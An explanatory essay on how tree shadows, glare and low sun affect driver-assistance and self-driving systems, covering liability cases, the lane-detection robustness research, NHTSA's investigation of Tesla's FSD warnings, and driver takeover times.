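Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve the blame. People normally deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. When a self-driving car follows a false lane line and someone dies, the driver, the engineers and the company may each have an excuse. The driver may have had no time to intervene. The engineers trained the network but didn't intend it to detect a false line, and may be unable to explain why it did. The company may have followed every rule.

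Elish suggests that the blame in such gaps often falls on human operators. A responsibility gap, where nobody seems to deserve the blame, differs from a moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on someone who doesn't deserve all of it.

The gap is smaller for tree shadows than this argument implies. Several carmakers list tree shadows in their manuals, so they can hardly claim that the hazard was unforeseeable. They also chose to let their systems operate on tree-shaded roads. Even if nobody could have predicted the exact error, engineers can be responsible for inadequate testing.

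The law could also make manufacturers compensate victims whenever their systems cause a crash, without requiring victims to show that any individual was careless. This would give manufacturers a reason to improve their systems, but a bereaved family could be paid without learning whether anyone had done wrong.

### The Florida verdict

A Florida case shows how a jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker, although light did not cause the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour with Autopilot on, while he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside, killing her and severely injuring him.

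In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely to blame, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had refused to settle for $60 million.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. On the jury's figures, that would reduce the total to about $170 million.

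The case is now before an appeals court. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence that the car had defects and that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

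The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had taken his eyes off the road, so it did not treat him as a moral crumple zone. A driver who was watching the road when a shadow misled the car would have a better case than McGee did, but Tesla could point to its specific warning about shadows on lane markings. The verdict doesn't show how a jury would weigh these facts.

Similar cases may rarely reach a jury. Fortune noted that many had been dismissed or settled before trial. Tesla settled another suit in June 2026 over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A settlement compensates the victims but leaves no public ruling on who was at fault.

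### People who never agreed to the risk

Benavides and Angulo were not using Autopilot. A driver can read the warnings and decide whether to switch a system on, but pedestrians cannot make that choice. They may also gain nothing from a journey that endangers them, while the driver gains convenience and the company gains data.

Germany's ethics commission addressed this imbalance. Its guidelines, which Awad and colleagues quote, state that those who create mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". That rules out saving a passenger by steering into a bystander, but it doesn't specify how much everyday risk a car may impose on bystanders.

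No pedestrian consents to every human driver, so individual consent can't be the standard for automated cars either. Society accepts the risk of ordinary cars on everyone's behalf through licences, traffic laws and compulsory insurance. It is reasonable to demand that a public authority make the same kind of decision about automated cars, with access to evidence of how they perform in poor light. Tesla's documents in the visibility investigation were almost entirely redacted, which makes it hard for the public to judge that decision.

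Consent matters less if the system is clearly safer than the driver it replaces, because pedestrians then benefit immediately, even though nobody asked them. But a better average safety record doesn't show that the system is safer on every road. A car that is safer overall could still be more dangerous than a human driver to people who cross in front of it at sunset.

### What safer perception would answer

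Many engineers think the attention to dilemmas is misplaced. Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, whom Keeling quotes, say any driver's main goal is to avoid harm, and that improvements are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving transport, warns that an obsession with dilemmas could damage the technology's potential to improve safety.

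Engineering better perception would probably save more lives than perfecting the ethical rule for choosing between victims. Suppose 1,000 people would die in crashes, and ten of those deaths would occur in crashes where the car could really choose who is hit. Even a perfect rule would save fewer than ten people, because someone dies whichever way the car turns. Better perception that prevented a tenth of all the deaths would save 100.

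This is a strong answer to anyone who wants manufacturers to work on dilemmas before they fix glare and shadow. Keeling replies that blaming trolley cases for not improving safety is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. The purpose of trolley cases is to test whether avoiding harm is all that matters, and the surgeon's case suggests it isn't.

Engineers can reply that better perception will prevent crashes, but this does less to settle who is responsible for those that remain. If it prevents nine crashes out of ten, the tenth still has a victim, and a court still has to decide whether the driver or the manufacturer is liable. Fewer crashes do make the risk to pedestrians easier to justify, but a manufacturer has to show that crashes have fallen before it can use that argument.

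### Would a perfect sensor settle it?

Imagining a perfect sensor is one way to separate the engineering questions from the moral ones. Such a sensor would immediately identify and correctly locate everything on the road in any light, but it couldn't predict what people would do next.

| Question | Would a perfect sensor settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is the dark band a shadow, a lane line or a person? | Yes |
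| May the car endanger one person to save another? | No. It would show who is in danger, but not whose risk should count for more |
| Who is to blame when a car hands over control in bad light? | It would prevent such handovers, but the same question would arise when a car hands over for another reason |
| Did the driver understand what the system could do? | No. That depends on what the company told the driver |
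| Who may approve a system that puts other road users at risk? | No, although there would be less risk to approve |

Most failures under a line of trees belong in the top row. The handover question is harder to place, because a better sensor could make it arise only rarely but wouldn't answer it. A manufacturer might reasonably spend its money on the sensor, but a driver charged with manslaughter still needs an answer.

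The test is also limited because no perfect sensor exists. As long as perception makes mistakes, someone has to decide how many are acceptable, how readily a car should brake for a doubtful shape, and whether some pedestrians may face more errors than others.

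## Is the fault in the sensor or in the interpretation?

A carmaker whose cars brake or swerve under trees can buy better cameras or improve the software that interprets their images. Which one helps depends on whether the camera failed to record the lane line or the software misread a clear picture of it.

### Slowing down at tree shadows

*Reality check* (2018), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, describes tests of five cars with Level 2 systems. One of them, a Tesla Model 3, slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles. Seven of these slowdowns coincided with tree shadows on the road, and the other five were for oncoming vehicles in another lane or vehicles crossing far ahead. The braking was mild and brief, and IIHS engineer Jessica Jermakian said that it did not create unsafe conditions, although harder braking in heavy traffic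 could.

The strength of the evidence linking the slowdowns to shadows depends on how much of the route was in shade, which IIHS did not report. If shadows covered a tenth of the route, the chance that seven or more of 12 randomly located slowdowns would fall on a shadow is about one in 20,000, but if they covered half, it is nearly 40%. The other five slowdowns had visible causes and these seven apparently did not, which makes the link to shadows more convincing.

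The result counts against the expectation that radar prevents such errors. Tesla began leaving out forward radar only in 2021, so this Model 3 had it and still slowed. The software may have given the camera more weight than the radar, or the radar may have contributed to the error, because an overhanging branch might return an echo at the same place as its shadow.

### What drivers and former employees report

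Owners' complaints to the regulator also leave the cause unclear. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11453711*, the owner of a 2018 Model 3 reports repeated emergency braking on California freeways, several times at the same place. It always happened on a clear, sunny day, seemingly when the car passed from deep shade into bright sun. The software may have misread the edge of the shade, but exposure lag is just as plausible, since a camera set for deep shade would briefly overexpose the sunlit road.

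In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11452965*, an Arizona owner blames overpass shadows for emergency braking that continued for years despite software updates. Overpasses also reflect radar, and the car may have braked for that echo instead. Driving the same stretch under cloud would help distinguish the two causes, because the overpass would still reflect radar without casting a shadow. Torque News describes an owner's video of a Tesla that had trouble with the shadows of power lines, or possibly with bike lane markings.

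Former Uber employees have claimed that the company's self-driving software classified the shadows of tree branches as moving objects, which Uber denied. A branch in the wind casts a moving shadow, so the software could have measured the movement correctly but mistaken the shadow for an object. Uber's test cars also carried lidar, which measures a shadowed road as flat. If the former employees were right, the software had the data to reject the false object but didn't use it.

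These reports concern false braking and false objects, not disengagements. A disengagement on a tree-lined road would not by itself show that shade was the cause, because country roads also have hills and bends, and a driver might well blame the trees for a problem caused by a hill. IIHS drove its test cars over three hills in Virginia whose crests hid the lane lines beyond them. The Volvo S90 switched off its steering assistance in four of 16 trials, then switched it back on when it detected the lines again. The BMW 5-series failed to stay in its lane in each of its 14 valid trials.

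### The crash in Alabama

Early in 2025, a new Tesla Model 3 left the road in Toney, Alabama, hit a tree and overturned. The driver, identified only as Wally in Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving veers off road, flips car in scary crash*, said that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on and that he was paying attention. He said the steering wheel turned rapidly after an oncoming car passed, and he had no time to react. The car's video, as Carscoops (2025) described it, shows a straight road in bright sun with long shadows. The impact came less than three seconds after the turn began.

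Electrek suggested that FSD may have mistaken the shadows for something it was about to hit, but called this speculation. Wally had asked Tesla for the car's data. The video shows shadows where the car swerved, but it cannot establish that FSD reacted to them.

In a forum thread, *Self driving cars are still decades away*, anonymous posters argue about a data report that apparently comes from this crash. The thread is weak evidence of what happened, because it does not name the driver and the posters disagree about how Tesla collects the data. But their argument shows why even a car's own records may not establish the cause.

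The posters disagree mainly about torque, the twisting force on the steering. One of them describes a sensor between the steering wheel and the steering rack that reads almost zero if nobody holds the wheel, even while the motor steers the car. If that is right, a large reading means that someone's hand or arm was on the wheel, but not necessarily that the person started the turn, because a driver who grips the wheel while the motor turns it also produces a reading. The direction of the force would help distinguish the two cases, since a driver who starts a left turn pulls left and one who resists it pulls right.

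It would also help to know whether the driver's force or the turn came first. The posters estimated that about 1.5 seconds passed between the first steering movement and the impact. If the report contains only one reading a second, as one of them suspected, it would have one or two readings from the whole swerve, which is too few to show the order.

Proving that FSD turned the wheel would not test the shadow theory, because the software might have reacted to the oncoming car. To test it, investigators would need to know what objects and lane lines the perception system reported just before the swerve.

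Accidental steering by drivers is common enough to take seriously. In 111 of the 467 crashes NHTSA categorized involving Tesla's older Autopilot system, nearly a quarter, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged the steering function. The driver in Alabama was using different software, so this does not establish what happened there.

The car's data changed the account of a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026. A Model 3 left the road and hit a house shortly after 8 p.m. The sun was low, but the car was heading east, away from it. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, confirmed that he had engaged FSD. But the car's data indicated that he had then overridden it, and *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living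 room* (Condon, 2026) reports that he had pressed the accelerator to full speed. His statement to police was true but omitted the most important fact, that he had overridden the software.

The Alabama crash has at least three possible explanations: a shadow, the oncoming car, or an accidental pull on the wheel. The public evidence does not rule out any of them.

### Testing lane software with simulated shadows

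Researchers can use a simulator to add a shadow to a road and leave everything else unchanged. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator for *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*. They tested 14 kinds of "environmental illusion", their term for natural features of a road scene that resemble or hide lane lines. Four are shadows, cast by streetlights, fences, railings and overhead wires. For each illusion, the team also tested an unaltered version of the scene, a comparison missing from the Toronto students' lane test.

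The team trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 images without illusions, then tested them on another 50,292. They measured accuracy as the share of points along the true lane lines that the detector placed within 20 pixels of the right position. They also used a stricter measure, the F1 score, which counts a line as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

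Precision is the share of reported lines that are real, and recall is the share of real lines that the detector finds. The table shows how many percentage points each type of illusion lowered the two scores by, averaged over the seven detectors.

| Illusion | Loss in accuracy | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians on the road | 3.0 | 7.2 |
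| Cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, while reflections reduced F1 slightly more than shadows did. The reflections include glare from low sun on a wet road, which can hide the lane lines completely. So in this benchmark, shadows that look like lane lines did about as much harm as light that hides the real ones.

The newer lane detector also scored higher with and without shadows, but shadows remained a weakness. With shadows, SCNN (2018) had an F1 score of 34.9 and CLRNet (2022) had 74.4. Shadows took 14.5 points off SCNN's score and 13.7 off CLRNet's, which were losses of 29% and 16% from their scores without shadows.

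The paper that introduced SCNN also introduced CULane, a dataset of more than 130,000 road images that has become a standard test for lane detection. CULane has separate test categories for shadow and "dazzle light". However, the images in each category show different roads, so a lower score for shadow could partly reflect worn paint or heavier traffic. Zhang and colleagues' paired scenes are better suited to measuring the effect of the shadow itself.

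For the benchmark, the team chose narrow shadows that look like lane lines and included no tree shadows. The losses therefore measure how badly a misleading shadow can affect a detector, not how often an ordinary one does. The averages also combine mild and severe versions of the illusions. Across all the illusions, the mildest reduced accuracy by 2.5 points and the most severe by 19.1.

Shadows hardly affected another type of software, vision-language models, which answer questions about a driving scene in words. The four models' average score fell by 0.56 points with shadows and by 3.51 points when traffic got in the way. But ChatGPT graded these answers on their meaning, and a model can correctly answer that the car should keep to its lane without knowing exactly where the edge of the lane is.

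### From false lines to false steering

A wrong lane line matters only if the car acts on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore let two driving systems, OpenPilot and LMDrive, steer a simulated car through eight of the scenes, five times each. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system, and LMDrive uses a vision-language model. They counted a failure when the illusion made the car move more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds.

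LMDrive's failure rate was 77.5% with illusions and 11.25% without them. The higher rate covers all the illusions together, so it does not show how often shadows alone caused a failure. In one case, sunlight through a railing cast bright lines on the road, and the car hit the roadside. Tyre marks led OpenPilot into a wall, and in the road-damage scenes it exceeded the sideways limit in 92.31% of frames.

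The test was also severe. The car started only 5 to 10 metres before the illusion, so the system had little clean road on which to locate the lane. On a real avenue, it would already have tracked the lane correctly for some distance. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of space on each side, and a shift of 0.285 metres uses only a third of that.

The team then tried two small robot vehicles on a tabletop road, using lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate damage. The one with a conventional lane detector completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and nine of 40 with them. For the other, which used vision-language models, the number of completed runs fell from 23 to four. These vehicles had real cameras, and the team found that shadows had partly hidden the lane boundaries in some failures, so the images themselves may have lost information.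 The first robot could also only go straight, turn left or turn right, so a small error in the lane's position could trigger a full turn.

### Bad images and good ones

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* describes the opposite experiment, in which the camera is at fault. Researchers altered images to imitate camera failures, fed them to six object detectors and a simulated self-driving agent, and compared the results with those for clean images. This experiment can show how much a system depends on its camera, but not whether the system would misread a perfect image. The two experiments also can't show which fault is worse, because this one mainly tested object detection and the other lane detection.

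Security research offers more direct evidence that a good image can mislead. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026), researchers cast patterns of light and shadow that lane detectors mistook for real lines. In a real-world trial, a car with a driver-assistance device left its lane. The pattern exploited how the software interprets brightness and did not require a camera fault. In simulated driving, 83.6% of participants did not notice the pattern, so a Level 2 driver might not expect the car to swerve. However, a pattern designed to deceive is a worst case, and ordinary tree shade will rarely match it.

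The best evidence from production cars is that NHTSA recorded fewer false-braking reports after Tesla changed its software, while the cars presumably kept their original cameras. If shadows caused much of the braking, this suggests that the main fault was in how the software interpreted the images. It isn't proof, because a software update can also change how a camera sets its exposure.

### Removing shadows from the image

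If the software misreads shadows, one remedy is to remove them before it looks for the lane. Many shadow-removal methods build on a simple model of how an image forms, which *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* sets out. For each pixel,

brightness = A × L × R

L is the light that would reach the surface without the shadow, and R is the fraction of light the surface reflects. A is the fraction of L that reaches the surface, so it is 1 in full sun and close to 0 in deep shade. The software estimates A and divides by it.

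Suppose sunlit asphalt has a brightness of 100 and sunlit paint 500, and a tree lets through a tenth of the light. In the shade, the asphalt drops to 10 and the paint to 50. Dividing both by 0.1 restores 100 and 500, so the software can again separate paint from asphalt by brightness alone.

The edge of the shadow is harder to correct. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so a branch 10 metres from the road surface casts a shadow whose edge fades over at least 9 centimetres, close to the width of many lane lines. Where the asphalt receives half the sunlight, its brightness is 50. If the software treats that strip as full shade and divides by 0.1, it gets 500, the same as sunlit paint, and creates a false lane line. Software can avoid this by estimating A separately for each pixel, but it must then follow the gradual edge accurately around every branch.

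Shadow removal can help the software find painted lines in the shade and ignore long dark stripes. It is less useful for a bright gap between two shadows, because brightness-based shadow removal tends to treat the gap as normal road and leave it unchanged, so a long, narrow gap still looks like paint.

In the same research, simple image clean-up, such as blurring or compression, gave only limited protection against deceptive patterns. Tracking the lane over time worked better. A tracker predicts the position of each lane line from earlier frames and discounts a new line that appears too far away. This kept the system from accepting 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lines, but about a third or more still got through, and a tracker may follow a shadow that drifts slowly away from the true line.

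### What broader training achieves

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness through training. Their method takes images on which a detector scores below average and finds areas where the features that influenced the detector do not match the true lanes. It then mixes those areas into other training images so that the detector learns to handle them.

The method raised the accuracy of two detectors by an average of 4.23%, compared with 1.24% for other training methods. The illusions had lowered the same detectors' accuracy by 4.4 and 5.3 points. If the gain is also in percentage points, it is nearly as large as the loss. But better training can raise accuracy on ordinary roads too, so the accuracy gap between shaded and unshaded roads may have shrunk by less than that.

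More training images do not necessarily teach a detector about shadows either. A detector the team trained on CULane had an F1 score of 76.7 on that dataset and 56.0 on the illusion benchmark. After further training on the benchmark's training set, which consists of simulated images without illusions, it scored 68.4 on the benchmark and lost only half a point on CULane. Since the added images contained no illusions, much of the 12-point gain probably came from learning what the simulator's roads look like.

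A detector trained only in the simulator scored 69.3 on the real roads in CULane, and 74.0 after further training on just 100 real images. Simulated scenes can therefore supply many of the examples a detector needs, but engineers would still want recordings of real tree-lined roads, with the same stretch recorded in sunshine and under cloud.

### An experiment that would separate the faults

Those paired recordings could also show whether the camera or the software is at fault. Engineers could mount a car's ordinary camera beside a much better one that exposes both sunlit and shaded road correctly. They would drive the same avenue under even cloud and in striped sunlight, run the same lane software on all the recordings, and compare its output with a precise map.

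Here is one possible set of results, with invented numbers of serious lane errors per 100 kilometres.

| Camera | Even cloud | Striped sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 9 |
| Reference | 1 | 7 |

Striped sunlight adds eight errors with the ordinary camera and six with the better one. A better camera would therefore prevent two of the eight, and the other six would need better software. If the better camera had made 2 errors in striped sunlight instead of 7, the camera would be the main problem.

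For a fair comparison, the engineers would have to convert the reference images into the format the software learned from, because unfamiliar images could cause new errors. The engineers should also record how many pixels are saturated and when each error occurs. Exposure lag should cause errors mainly in the first few frames after the light changes, while misreading a shadow can cause errors for as long as the shadow stays in view.

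An easier check is to show people the exact frames the software received and ask them to mark the lane. If they agree on a line that matches the map, but the software places it half a metre away, the image contained the information and the software misread it. If they can't see the line either, the camera probably failed to capture it.

The difficulty is finding enough errors. At the rate IIHS observed in 2018, one slowdown at a tree shadow every 26 miles, a few days of driving would produce enough. Current cars may make such mistakes so rarely that a test team would have to drive for months. A company with a large fleet could instead replay recordings of moments when its cars braked or swerved for no reason, along with recordings of the same roads when nothing went wrong. It would need the raw sensor readings, because processing may have removed detail that the sensor captured.

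## Does the warning come in time?

Whether the camera or the software is at fault, a Level 2 system relies on the driver to catch the error. That works only if the car detects the loss of visibility and warns the driver early enough, or if the driver spots the trouble without a warning. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) gives drivers that warning. The agency's documents on the case list glare, fog and dust as the conditions involved, but not striped shadow.

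### From one death to nine crashes

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA later linked the crash to three others in which a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. One of those three involved a reported injury.

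On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the problem suspected at that stage as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step that Just Auto says the agency must take before it can pursue a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It defines the suspected defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

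In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The car therefore missed the hazard and also gave the driver no timely warning that it might.

Tesla had already been working on the warning. It began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. NHTSA refers to "updates made in response to known subject crashes", which suggests that the two were connected. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, it might only have alerted the driver earlier, without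 stopping the car.

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

However, crashes alone can't show how often the warning comes too late, because a timely warning usually prevents the crash. Suppose glare hides a stopped car on 1,000 occasions, and on 990 of them the driver gets a timely alert and brakes. If the other ten end in crashes, every recorded crash will involve a late or missing alert, even though the system worked 99% of the time. The nine cases show that the warning can fail when it matters, but calculating the failure rate also requires data on drives that didn't end in a crash.

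These findings also don't transfer easily to a tree-lined road. For this investigation, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as "airborne obscurants or light sources", that the car cannot clear and that stop it from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. A row of shadows is neither an obscurant nor a light source, and a camera image of the shadows can be too sharp to count as degraded.

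### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026, which asked about photon counting and "Radar Saves Us", contains 24 numbered requests. Several of them break the warning into steps that engineers can time. For each version of Tesla's detection strategy since 2020, NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to

- recognise an obscured view after the obscurity first comes into view,
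- decide whether to stay engaged or disengage,
- alert the driver after first detecting the condition, and
- disengage after the alert.

Tesla must also describe any braking or steering the car does at or before disengagement, and list the conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The list could include striped shadow, if Tesla regards it as a reduced visibility condition.

For each crash, the agency wants the number of visibility alerts during the drive, the time between the last alert and the impact, and the car's speed when it hit. Tesla must sort the alerts into visual, visual with sound, and "non-driver facing". The last category could reveal cases in which the software detected poor visibility but did not warn the driver.

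NHTSA also asked for counts of correct and incorrect detections by two versions of Tesla's vision failsafe, and what trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false detections and unnecessary braking. A manufacturer might want fewer alarms because drivers would soon learn to ignore a detector that is usually wrong. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 out of 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 90 of those minutes but also reacts to 2% of the clear ones gives 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms are right. Raising the threshold removes many of the false alarms, but the detector then misses some periods of poor visibility or detects them later.

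### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the audible chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it had studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

Tesla could have had a good reason, since a red warning with a chime overstates the danger if the car can still drive safely in slight haze, and frequent chimes annoy people. But drivers can see a silent message only if they look at the screen, and a driver squinting into the sun may be watching the road intently and miss it.

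Research on takeovers gives some support to the concern. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that drivers took over sooner when the request came with a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or there was no request. Most of those experiments tested an explicit request to take control, whereas Tesla's alert may indicate only that performance has fallen, so the size of the effect could differ, but its direction is unlikely to change.

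### What drivers believe the car can do

NHTSA also listed 15 public statements, mostly posts by Tesla and Musk. For each, it asked whether the statement is consistent with what Tesla designed the system to do and with what the system has done in testing or use, whether it implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla has taken steps to correct or clarify it.

Two of the statements are directly about visibility. Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" in reply to a video a driver had recorded from inside the car. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to someone who posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

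Others concern the driver's attention. When a driver asked whether he could text while using a particular version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver who made and drank an espresso, leaned the seat back until the wheel was out of reach and said he could perhaps take a nap.

Electrek sees these requests as documentary evidence of the gap between what Tesla sells and what the system can do. They are also relevant to timing. A driver who expects trouble in low sun will already be looking for it, while one who believes the car handles all conditions has to discover the problem, look up and work out what is happening. Tesla can answer that its website and manuals tell drivers to supervise at all times. In its first example, NHTSA acknowledges this but notes that one web page puts the statement in a footnote in smaller print.

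The agency had already warned Tesla in May 2024 that its posts could give a false impression of the system, and it published the warning that November, according to Digital Trends' *Tesla posts exaggerate self-driving capacity, safety regulators say*. In a later query, NHTSA (2025) objected to recommending the system to drivers who may not be able to supervise it continuously. It also cited a statement from August 2025 that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

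Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, and the agency agreed the next day. The deadline for the crash-by-crash alert records moved to 23 September, while answers about the timing intervals, the marketing claims and the alert change were still due in August. A Digital Trends (2026) timeline of federal action on Tesla, which runs to October, shows neither a recall nor a closure in the case, and the investigation still appeared to be open in early December.

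### How far a car travels before the driver is ready

Takeover time is the time a driver needs to regain control after a warning or disengagement. It averaged about 2.7 seconds across the studies that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined, though the averages of individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they held a phone or did another task that took their eyes off the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

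Drivers take longer to resume control when they are under no time pressure. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator, who read a magazine on some drives and monitored the system on others. Individual takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

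At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), these times become long stretches of road.

| Measure | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest experiment average | 0.7 s | 21 m |
| Average across experiments | 2.7 s | 81 m |
| Slowest experiment average | about 20 s | about 600 m |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's test | 25.7 s | 771 m |
| Steady steering in Merat and colleagues' test | 35–40 s | 1,050–1,200 m |

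The driver then still has to avoid the hazard, and braking hard at 8 metres per second squared takes another 56 metres from this speed. An average driver who has to stop for a stationary car therefore needs the alert at least 137 metres away, or 4.6 seconds before they would hit it.

An alert that comes three seconds before impact is nearly useless for braking. At 30 metres a second, the car has 90 metres left and covers 81 of them before the average driver acts. Braking over the last nine metres cuts the speed only to 27.5 metres a second. A quick swerve might still work if the next lane is free, but a driver who has just looked up may not know whether it is.

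The software also takes time. If it takes one second to recognise the glare and half a second more to issue the alert, the car travels another 45 metres, which brings the total to 182 metres. This is why NHTSA wants a separate figure for each interval. Tesla could shorten the recognition time by improving the detector and the alert delay by changing the alert rules, while a better chime would shorten only the driver's response time.

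These figures don't apply directly to every Level 2 driver. Many of the experiments tested higher levels of automation, in which people could read or play games until the car alerted them to take over. A driver who keeps both hands on the wheel and watches the road, as Tesla requires, should react faster than average. But participants in an experiment know that something will probably happen, unlike a commuter on an uneventful road. An alert timed for the average driver also comes too late for many slower drivers.

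Striped shadow leaves even less time, because the driver may get no alert. The car described earlier has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane. If it follows a false line and drifts sideways at half a metre a second, it reaches the real lane line in 1.7 seconds. An attentive driver who feels the wheel move could correct the drift in that time, but one who needs the average 2.7 seconds could not, even without counting the time it takes to notice the drift. In the Alabama crash, the car hit the tree less than three seconds after the wheel turned.

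### The sun in the driver's eyes

A handover in low sun has a further weakness, which is that the driver is looking in the same direction as the camera. Some of the sunlight that enters the eye scatters inside it and spreads a veil of light over the whole view. Lighting engineers estimate the brightness of this veil, in candelas per square metre, with the formula

veil = 10 × E / θ²

E is the sunlight reaching the eye, in lux, and θ is the angle, in degrees, between the sun and the person's line of sight.

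Suppose the sun delivers 30,000 lux from 10 degrees off the driver's line of sight. The veil then has a brightness of 3,000 candelas per square metre. In the same units, suppose a shaded road has a brightness of 100 and a pedestrian in dark clothes 50. Without the veil, the road is twice as bright as the pedestrian. The veil raises these values to 3,100 and 3,050, a difference of less than 2%, which is close to the smallest the eye can detect. Blocking the sun with the visor restores the original contrast, but it takes time and a free hand.

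Trees cast striped shadows on the road, but they also darken the pedestrians beneath them. A low sun beyond the trees can then hide a pedestrian from both the driver and the camera. If the system disengages at that moment, the driver taking over may see no better than the camera.

Human drivers are more likely to have a life-threatening crash in bright sunlight, though not only because of glare. *Life-Threatening Motor Vehicle Crashes in Bright Sunlight* (Donald Redelmeier and Sheharyar Raza, 2017) covers 6,962 patients admitted to a large Canadian trauma centre after crashes over 20 years. It compares the weather at the time and place of each crash with the weather there at the same hour a week earlier and a week later. The risk was 16% higher in bright sunlight than in normal weather.

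The increase was greatest in the early afternoon, when the sun is usually high, so low sun in drivers' eyes can't be the main explanation. Redelmeier and Raza suggest that bright light creates illusions that make people misjudge distance. The comparison does not fully rule out the possibility that people drive more, or faster, on fine days. The study supports treating human vision as fallible in sunlight, but it does not measure how much worse drivers are at taking over from the car when dazzled.

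The many takeover experiments run in simulators do not measure it either. An ordinary projector or screen is far too dim to reproduce the sun, so participants could see the road clearly as soon as they looked up. Drivers facing real glare may need longer than 2.7 seconds to take over.

### Watching the driver in sunlight

A car can compensate for a slow or distracted driver by monitoring the driver's attention and warning earlier when it lapses. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to Digital Trends, Tesla's manual states that this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting, when something covers the camera, or when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes.

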